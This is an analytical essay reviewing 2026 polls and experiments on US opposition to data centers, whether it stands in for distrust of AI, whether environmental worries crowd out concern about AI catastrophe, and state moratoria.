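Surveys of this kind compare people who already differ in many ways. Researchers at the National Security Institute tried to avoid this problem by running an experiment, described in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026). They randomly assigned each of 809 adults to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Participants said how they would feel about having the facility within 10 miles of home, how much it would benefit groups ranging from themselves to the whole country, and how opportunistic they thought its builder was. They also wrote down the thoughts that came to mind.

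People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill. They expected the data center to benefit the town least, but to benefit the country almost as much as the nuclear plant. It was the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. A third of the people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always as an advantage. Only 15 percent of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did doubted that the jobs would come. People also thought data center developers were the most likely of the four kinds of developer to break promises and harm the community to get ahead.

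The researchers concluded that opponents are judging the AI industry. One of them, Maura Austin, told a public radio reporter, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*). The study's design can't support that firm a conclusion. Random assignment shows that the type of facility caused the differences in people's answers, but not which feature of the facility did. Data centers differ from warehouses in their jobs, electricity use, water use and novelty as well as in their connection with AI, and no group considered a data center unrelated to AI.

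Several of the results fit the explanation that people object to the buildings at least as well as the explanation that they object to AI. Residents who expect a data center to use local resources, employ few people and benefit people elsewhere have good reason to oppose it, whether or not it runs AI. Distrust of the developers is better evidence that the objection is to AI, but it could also come from news about how they have treated other towns.

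The National Security Institute has a stake in the subject. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) opens by claiming that American security will depend on data centers, and treats public opinion as a resource the country needs to build them. That interest doesn't clearly favor either explanation for the opposition, but it explains why the researchers ask how much support would cost and where the money should go.

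The comparison with warehouses also helps test whether people oppose data centers because they dislike technology companies. Most Americans associate distribution warehouses with Amazon, one of the largest builders of data centers, and they like the warehouses. Masley uses other polls to argue that dislike of the companies doesn't explain the opposition. Only 5 percent of Americans have a strongly unfavorable view of Google, 7 percent of Microsoft and 8 percent of Amazon. The figure for Meta is 22 percent, but favorable views of it still exceed unfavorable ones by 13 points, while opposition to data centers exceeds support by about 60 points. However, in a July poll commissioned by ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, 80 percent agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities in data center negotiations. But people tend to agree with statements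 of this sort, and a complaint about how a company negotiates over a data center is partly a complaint about the data center itself.

A cleaner experiment would be to describe the same building to everyone, including its size, water use, power use and jobs, but tell some people it will run AI and others it will store hospital records. Masley cites a similar poll in which people liked an AI data center meaningfully less than a traditional one. He points out that this could reflect dislike of AI, but AI data centers are also usually much larger, and people who know that may expect more strain on the grid. For its headline figure, Gallup (2026) asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence", so nobody in that poll considered the building apart from its purpose.

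### People who dislike AI oppose data centers more

Public First has the most direct evidence linking opinions of AI to opposition to data centers. In its August 2026 survey, Americans who believed that AI is bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers than other people were. Some of them are pessimists who dislike any new development, but the gap was far wider for data centers than for other projects. The survey also supports the simpler explanation that people object to the data centers themselves. When people had to choose between concerns, they mostly chose resources and costs, and when they picked among hypothetical data centers, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs.

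People who are angry about a data center could also decide, as a result, that AI is bad for society. The survey's other sponsor was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 46 percent opposed a data center in their community and 26 percent supported one, the lowest support for any of ten kinds of development. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, compared data centers to highways and warned that blocking them would make the country lose its lead in AI, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

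Milltown Partners reached a similar conclusion from a larger survey of 6,872 registered voters, whom it recruited from online panels in May, as Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports. RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did. Milltown advises leading AI companies and advertises its report as a guide to the messages most likely to move public opinion.

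Bove's article leads with another of Milltown's findings, that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, but this is weak evidence that opponents aren't objecting to the buildings. Bove also gives 8 percent as the share of Americans who know for sure that they live near one, while Pew calculated that about 38 percent live within five miles of one, so the figure measures what people have noticed. More important, pollsters ask how people would feel about a *new* data center near their home. People who have never lived near one can object for entirely local reasons, just as people with no landfill nearby object to getting one. When Milltown asked voters about their reasons, 67 percent pointed to rising energy bills and about half were concerned about the local environment. The only one of these reasons that concerned AI was also about money: 59 percent thought that corporations would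 keep the gains from it.

Milltown reports that nearly half of its respondents supported a temporary ban on data center construction and only 16 percent opposed one, though only 34 percent would have opposed a data center near their own home. Local concerns alone don't easily explain this result, because people who cared only about their own neighborhood would be more likely to oppose a nearby data center than to support a general ban. Some of the ban's supporters may want a pause on AI, but others may want time for legislators to write rules on electricity bills.

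A YouGov survey for the Salata Institute, a climate research center at Harvard, found a strong local motive in November 2025, before most of the rise. It asked 1,000 Americans what a large facility would do to their area and whether they would support it. The institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) converts the answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses 0.61. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects.

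He then looked at which beliefs went with support. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them, but about half of that difference disappeared once he accounted for other beliefs. The expected effect on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else. This result is less informative than it seems, because saying a data center would make local life worse is close to saying you oppose it. The survey's list of beliefs also included nothing about AI, so any dislike of AI could have shown up as a low rating for quality of life.

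### What safety rules do to opposition

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors stricter rules for advanced AI, polled 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026 to test whether AI safety rules would make people more willing to accept a data center. The institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that 57 percent would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, and 21 percent would allow it. With safety guardrails, 38 percent would keep the same data center out and 47 percent would allow it.

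The 19-point drop favors the proxy explanation, because rules about AI should have made no difference to people who cared only about water and bills. But an offer of rules may please people whatever the rules are about. Other sponsors have also found that voters like the conditions they prefer. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June memo for the clean energy campaign Climate Power, found voters receptive to local data centers that run on wind and solar power. In ARI's poll, 57 percent preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills to a moratorium, and none of those rules concerned AI. The AI Policy Institute could have separated the two effects by offering some voters a data center with strict rules on noise. If opposition had fallen by 19 points in that group too, the cause would have been the word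 "guardrails" rather than the rules about AI.

The description of the first data center may also have widened the gap. Telling voters that a project has "no AI-specific rules" suggests that something is missing, which could put them off by itself. The institute's other main result, that voters preferred a data center with guardrails to one without rules by 74 to 6 percent, is weak evidence of acceptance, because a person who wants neither can still prefer the regulated one. By the institute's own figures, two thirds of the opposition remained with the safety rules in place.

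Evidence on Masley's own side had similar problems. He had cited a survey in which support seemed to rise 31 points when voters learned that a data center would reuse its water for ten years. A reader pointed out that 31 percent of voters had become *more* supportive, which could mean only that they moved from strongly to somewhat opposed, and Masley withdrew the point.

### How AI can matter to people who never mention it

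The evidence best fits a mixture, in which concerns about the buildings account for most of the recent rise in opposition and opinions of AI make those concerns harder to answer. Residents weigh a project's burden on them against its purpose. A town might give a million gallons of water a day to a hospital or a factory with 2,000 jobs but refuse it to a product that residents consider useless or harmful. Someone who refuses for that reason sincerely objects to the water use, and is also judging AI. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, quotes a similar complaint from Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan candidate for Congress, who described a warehouse that buzzes all day and threatens the water table so that someone else can ask ChatGPT "meaningless questions".

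Masley accepts a weaker version of this. He suggests that people see too little benefit in AI to bother checking whether the bad things they have heard about data centers are true. Garimella, a researcher who has studied data centers for about a year, puts more weight on the public's leverage over technology companies. The companies need land, zoning changes and permits, and for the first time in twenty years ordinary people control something the companies can't do without.

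AI may also have shaped the opposition to data centers through its effect on the people who report on them. Caulfield (2026), in *Note on Masley’s “I think the data center backlash*, mostly agrees with Masley about voters, but asks why there have been so many stories about data centers and so few about the government's support for coal plants, which are deadlier. He argues that reporters, academics and online influencers feel AI's effects on their own work every day, so a story about AI seems more important to them. Journalists' preoccupation with AI could then lead voters to form opinions that are entirely about water. Caulfield offers this as a possibility and has no data on it.

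He also offers an explanation for the speed of the rise that doesn't assume a hidden motive. Most Americans know what their party thinks about coal plants and wind farms, and party loyalty limits how unpopular either can become. Data centers became news before politicians had taken sides, so negative stories could persuade Democrats and Republicans alike. If he is right, opinion will become more partisan as the parties take positions. In CNBC's October poll, Democrats were already twice as likely to be opposed as MAGA supporters.

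### How many opponents fear a catastrophe

None of these surveys measured how many opponents fear a catastrophe from AI. In Gallup's survey, at most 27 percent of opponents mentioned AI as a reason, and that figure includes concerns about jobs, privacy, misinformation and the view that AI is a waste of money. Fear of catastrophe is probably a stated reason for fewer than one in ten opponents, though this is a guess.

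Most supporters of the proxy explanation don't claim that opponents of data centers are worried about catastrophic risk. Brookings emphasizes people's livelihoods, Milltown economic fairness, and Featherstone the power of tech moguls. Vila comes closest when he says that some opponents see blocking data centers as a way to stop AI development, but people can want to stop AI for many reasons. The AI Policy Institute's result doesn't establish this either, because voters who hear "safety guardrails" may think of children or private data. Of the 13 areas in Annenberg's survey, Americans expected AI to do the most harm to privacy and children's safety online.

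Fear of catastrophe would also be an odd reason to oppose one building. A company that can't build in one county will usually build in another, and the danger from a powerful AI system is the same wherever its servers are. People with that fear have more reason to want a national or international halt, so a poll question about a data center within three miles of home is a poor way to find them. A pollster could ask opponents whether they would still object if the company moved the project to another state.

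## Does attention to AI's environmental harm reduce concern about catastrophe?

Few people who oppose data centers mention catastrophe, but attention to data centers could still affect how seriously everyone else takes that risk. Researchers have tested whether warnings about extinction lower concern about AI's present harms, but nobody appears to have tested whether news about AI's water and electricity use lowers concern about extinction. The closest evidence comes from research on other pairs of worries, from tests of campaign messages, and from September 2026, when both subjects were in the news.

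### Why one worry might crowd out another

The usual psychological argument for crowding out is the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so a new threat leaves less worry for older ones. *Credible Threat*, which compares how people perceived the coronavirus and climate change, also calls this a "worry budget". Much of the research is about climate change, which develops slowly while more urgent dangers keep arising.

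The fall in American concern about climate change after the 2008 financial crisis seemed at first to support the hypothesis. In 2011 the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz challenged the economic explanation in 2017, using surveys that followed the same Americans through the downturn. People whose own finances or local economy had worsened were no more likely than others to lose their belief in climate change. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz suspected that changing messages from politicians had caused the decline.

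The pandemic was a harder test because it frightened almost everyone at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all decreased during the pandemic, and calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

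Part of the disagreement may come from treating attention and concern as the same thing. Someone who stops reading about climate change during a lockdown may still tell a pollster that it is a grave threat. Similarly, a month of stories about data centers could lead people to talk less about extinction without changing how dangerous they think AI is.

News space is limited too, so a newsroom with one AI reporter has to choose between covering a county hearing on a data center and covering a safety test. But energy and local government reporters write many of the data center stories, which may displace coverage of roads or schools instead. In CARMA's analysis of leading outlets, environmental impact accounted for only 4 percent of the objections to AI, probably too little to displace much. Local papers cover data centers far more, but they probably never published much about human extinction.

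### Why worries might reinforce each other

Unlike the pandemic and climate change, which have separate causes, water use and loss of control are both dangers of AI, and the same companies are responsible for both. Bad news about one may therefore worsen people's opinion of the technology as a whole. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging a technology's risks by one's general feeling about it. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues told some people that a technology such as nuclear power had low benefits, and many of them then rated its risks higher, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. If people judge AI the same way, a story about a chatbot wasting water could make AI seem more dangerous in every respect.

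People who distrust AI companies over water use could also come to distrust them on safety, and distrust of these companies is common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45 percent of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 percent answered "not so much".

*Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* reports that people who reacted more emotionally to the pandemic also rated climate change as more likely and more serious. The paper suggests that one crisis may sensitize people to another, but anxious people would worry more about both anyway.

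### The charge of distraction, in both directions

Critics who work on AI's present harms, a field often called AI ethics, were the first to argue that attention to one kind of AI risk distracts from another. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The journal Nature responded with an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that year that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

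These critics include environmental damage among the harms they think the public is overlooking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, and the resulting hype and investment distract people from present harms. The paper responds that the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. It adds that even if talk of extinction did attract investors, people wouldn't necessarily neglect present harms, and companies have reason to worry about any harm that damages their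 brand. The paper takes more seriously another version, in which technology executives use their prominence in the debate to argue for self-regulation.

If warnings about extinction do attract investors, they add to AI's environmental footprint, because more investment in AI means more data centers. This would be true even if everyone remained as worried about the footprint as before.

People who fear catastrophe make the reverse charge. Masley makes it in the most detail, in an essay he describes as "way more speculative than what I usually write". He calls public attention a scarce resource and worries that anger about data centers is using it up, possibly at the expense of safety legislation. He also thinks exaggerated claims about AI's footprint keep people from noticing how capable AI has become. The original charge and its reverse could both be true, since subjects that compete for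 attention take it from each other.

### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The best evidence on either charge comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

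Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with the opening text of each article. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

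Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (significant) | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (significant); +0.31 on a 10-point scale |
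| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (significant) | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale; +0.14 on a 10-point scale |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | +0.07 on a 10-point scale |
| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | +0.11 on a 10-point scale |

"Significant" here means statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by chance.

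The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study they raised that concern slightly, as the reinforcement account predicts, but the effect was weaker and not significant in the third study. Only the 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms supports the distraction argument. That drop was not quite significant after the correction and disappeared in the larger third study, so it was probably due to chance.

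Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, even though one includes biased software and the other includes extinction. People who consider an outcome unrealistic may not think hard about how bad it would be.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because groups working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts. The experiments could not show such a benefit, because they studied individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that a finding about individuals leaves open whether talk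 of extinction affects funding or regulators' priorities.

The design of the experiments also made crowding out harder to detect. People answered within minutes of reading five headlines, and they could rate every danger highly, whereas an editor with one free page or a voter with one vote has to choose between issues.

### Has anyone tested the reverse?

Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't imply that environmental news leaves concern about catastrophe unchanged. A warning about extinction presents AI as powerful, and people can easily believe that a powerful technology will also take jobs or spread misinformation. Because a story about wasted water doesn't present AI this way, it could affect other worries quite differently.

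Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms and then rate existential risks. Their article plots that group's ratings but doesn't estimate how the reading affected them. The data are in a public archive, so another researcher could calculate the effect quickly. But the result would be weak evidence about attention to environmental harm, because the immediate harms that the article discusses are biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs.

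Two other studies came close to testing this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answered again. One packet contained "Doomsday" articles about severe, large-scale risks. The others varied in whether they described AI in human terms, and none was about AI's environmental footprint. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), researchers gave people a browser extension that showed them the environmental impact of their ChatGPT queries. They then asked what users had learned and how much they cared about that impact, but not whether AI is dangerous. A study like this could test the effect on concern about catastrophe if it also asked how capable AI is and how likely it is to cause one.

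### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners want to know which topics will get people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

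Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these psychological mechanisms operate for AI.

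Participants had to choose between messages, so one could gain only if another lost. Someone who found all 18 alarming would still have had to pick a least persuasive one each time. Because the method forces the messages to compete, it can show which ones people find more persuasive, but not whether everyday worries crowd out fear of extinction.

Messages about one catastrophic risk, weapons of mass destruction, did have moderate success, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest participants. People may find it easier to imagine a weapon than losing control of AI. None of the six themes was environmental, so the test doesn't show whether messages about water or electricity would have done better than those about existential risk. The results for jobs suggest that messages about higher household bills might have.

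Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare. They peaked in May 2023, when the statement on extinction came out, and barely changed around the international AI safety summit that November. A smaller peak came in August 2025, during a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers consider the smaller peak incidental. Still, if attention to one harm of AI reliably displaced attention to another, searches about extinction should have fallen that month instead of rising.

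They also argue that everyday worries can help reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also be useful against catastrophe. They warn that such campaigns could get no further than superficial measures like age limits. Environmental worries seem less likely to help reduce catastrophic risk, because the obvious remedies for a data center's water and power use are a different cooling system and a fairer electricity tariff, and neither requires testing an AI model.

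Their surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, conducted in June 2025, show that people can hold both worries. Members of one group, which they call "World Guardians" and estimate at 31 million people, worry more than average about climate change, expect AI to make it worse, and are also concerned about AI's role in warfare and politics. Sixty percent of them want more regulation of AI, the highest share of any group. However, the researchers picked this group out of twenty partly because of its concern about AI, so it can't be used to estimate how common the combination is.

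### Does "wasteful" lead people to conclude "useless"?

Masley has proposed that environmental news could lower concern about catastrophe by making people doubt that AI is powerful. On this account, people who hear that every prompt is terrible for the environment find it hard to believe that the same prompt is doing something "shockingly powerful", so they decide that AI is useless. Most warnings about catastrophe depend on AI being, or becoming, very capable, and people who consider it useless dismiss them as hype. Masley thinks social pressure strengthens this effect, because admitting that AI might be powerful seems to give some status to data centers that one's friends consider evil.

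The second route he describes is a lack of personal experience with chatbots. He kept meeting people who had never tried one, and they almost always told him that chatbots were bad for the environment. He thinks the easiest way to start taking the danger seriously is to watch how quickly the models improve, which people who avoid them never see.

People who consider AI wasteful may conclude that it is useless, but they won't necessarily. Private jets and fighter planes waste a lot of fuel, and few people doubt that they work. Someone who reads that a company is building a data center that will use as much electricity as a million homes might conclude that the company expects to create something powerful. Even people who consider AI useless might worry about it more, since in Finucane and Slovic's experiments, people who heard that a technology had few benefits tended to consider it more dangerous.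 But a useless AI system could hardly escape human control, whereas a nuclear plant can melt down however little electricity it sells. The affect heuristic may therefore raise concern about AI in general without raising concern about loss of control.

Polls offer an indirect test of Masley's mechanism. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to consider data centers bad for the environment, and they are also more worried about extinction. If the mechanism were strong across the whole public, they should be less worried. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Democrats see a high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction, compared with 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 70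 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and 60 percent of Trump voters, saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. These gaps are weak evidence against Masley, because the parties differ in many other ways. For example, President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured his supporters. Comparing Democrats who have heard a lot about data centers with Democrats who have heard little would be more informative.

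The evidence doesn't support the second route either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans, and 48 percent of daily users, were worried about AI in August. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people who hadn't used AI in the past month were much more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country. Neither survey asked specifically about catastrophe, and people who already dislike AI tend not to use it. Even so, if familiarity made people more alarmed, figures like these should show some sign of it.

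Masley may still be right about a smaller group. His account best fits people who share the view in *Stochastic Parrots* that AI is dangerous because it is incapable. But some of them doubted AI's abilities before they objected to its environmental footprint, so the footprint didn't lead them to dismiss the danger. In the Politico poll, 22 percent of Americans said that AI posed a very small risk to humanity or none, which sets a rough upper limit on the group's size. Probably only a small fraction of that 22 percent dismiss the danger because of AI's footprint.

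### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views of his post on X the next day, and Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, reported over 150 million the day after. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so these totals include repeat views and people who scrolled past. But the story also reached major broadcasters and newspapers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down.

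The timing makes this a natural test of crowding out, because opposition to local data centers had reached its highest level yet in Heatmap's polls a month earlier. If concern about data centers had used up people's capacity to worry about AI, the public would have been indifferent to the warnings.

They didn't, but it is hard to measure how much opinion changed. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports one from about three months before Coxon's resignation. The table compares these two with three polls taken afterward.

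| Date | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles) | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore) | About two thirds at least "moderate" |
| September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
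| October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News) | 33% high risk |

The swings between rows are unlikely to reflect real changes in opinion. The pollsters used different wording, answer scales and samples, and these differences could easily produce all of the variation. Read as a trend, the first two rows would look like strong evidence of crowding out, since fear of extinction would have halved while opposition to data centers rose sharply. But the next two rows would then show a large recovery, and the last row a collapse within weeks. The table shows that a large minority or a majority of Americans took the danger seriously both before and after the surge, but not whether their number grew.

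One question, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, stayed the same. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that it would, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, 53 percent said so. People hadn't become more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, despite the most prominent warnings about extinction in three years and six months of growing opposition to data centers. But the question is about daily life, and someone who fears extinction in ten years may still find a chatbot useful today.

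Concern about data centers also seems to have persisted through the surge. In October, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities, according to ABC News. Politico also found much more opposition in October than in January to data centers within three miles of people's homes. Nobody asked the same question just before and just after Coxon's post, so a small or brief drop in concern could have gone unnoticed.

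These results are evidence against the strongest form of crowding out, in which people preoccupied with water and electricity can't take in a warning about extinction. They also suggest that many people hold both concerns. If two thirds of Americans oppose new data centers and two thirds see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, at least a third must do both. This overlap is only approximate because the two figures come from different polls. ABC's poll asked the same people about both subjects but used a stricter question about extinction. Two thirds opposed data centers and one third saw a high risk of extinction, so the two groups could in principle have no members in common, though this is very unlikely.

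A weaker form of crowding out is still possible. Without two years of stories about data centers, Coxon's warning might have produced more fear, or the fear might have lasted longer. No poll can show what would have happened. The events of September were also unusual, because an insider's resignation and the chief executive's appeal came within days of each other. An ordinary report on AI safety gets far less attention, and a story about a well running dry could easily displace it.

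Surveys of concern are also a poor measure of priorities, where competition between worries should be easiest to see. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. The 16 percent who named AI as a policy priority in Navigator's September poll may have been thinking of jobs or a nearby data center rather than catastrophe.

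## Do data center fights displace AI safety rules in politics?

Voters can worry about many things at once, but legislatures pass few laws on any subject, and politicians want credit for the ones they pass. Masley thinks data center bans could therefore become a substitute for AI safety rules. He fears that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate AI companies heavily to prevent catastrophes. A politician who passes a moratorium, or merely calls for one, would then get credit for "Doing something about AI", and voters may consider a later bill regulating AI models unnecessary. Masley says he doesn't know whether this will happen, and that the public could end up with both data center bans and safety rules.

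In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI companies can tolerate losing many of their proposed sites. In their view, the companies would rather argue about how fast they build than about what their products do to schools and medicine. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centers this year, and the market for business software alone is about twice that size.

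Their evidence is that opponents mostly defeat speculative, early proposals. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build.

However, Schneier and Sanders want the public to turn from data centers to the wealth and political influence of AI companies, not to catastrophic risk. They propose publicly controlled AI systems and taxes on AI computation. They consider much of the talk about AI safety to be marketing, because it makes the products sound powerful. A politician who took their advice would focus less on data centers but might not write a safety law.

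Others expect data center fights to help safety rules by drawing politicians' attention to AI and making rules for models look moderate. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (unrelated to the polling company Public First). In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him on the White House's bet that very limited regulation would be enough: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment." He meant Senator Sanders, who, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has proposed a national moratorium on data centers. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when a drastic demand makes a milder one easier to accept. For example, a company that faces a ban on construction may become more willing to accept audits and incident reports.

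We would expect politicians who restrict data centers to do less to regulate AI models afterward if Masley is right, and support for regulating models to grow once a data center moratorium becomes a real threat if Carson is.

### Moratoria and vetoes in 2026

New York has gone furthest. On June 4 its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The act would stop permits for a year for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) adds that it would require environmental impact assessments, separate rates for electricity and water, and labor protections.

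Governor Kathy Hochul took a narrower and faster route than the legislature, signing an executive order on July 14 that places a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Linklaters describes it as the first statewide moratorium in the country. On December 2, supporters of the legislature's act held a rally to urge her to sign it, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

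In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, restricted data center development during an election year. On August 3 he ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a grid connection and barred any project from moving forward until regulators finished the audit, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the grid operator expected to finish that month. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits.

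His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the audit would do too little and called for a moratorium, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. She beat him in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that her moratorium would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. None of these conditions concerns AI models.

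Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project with strong support in its host town, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that her successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, both favor a pause. Vermont's governor also vetoed a data center bill. Arizona took the milder step of halting new sales tax breaks for data centers for three years, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

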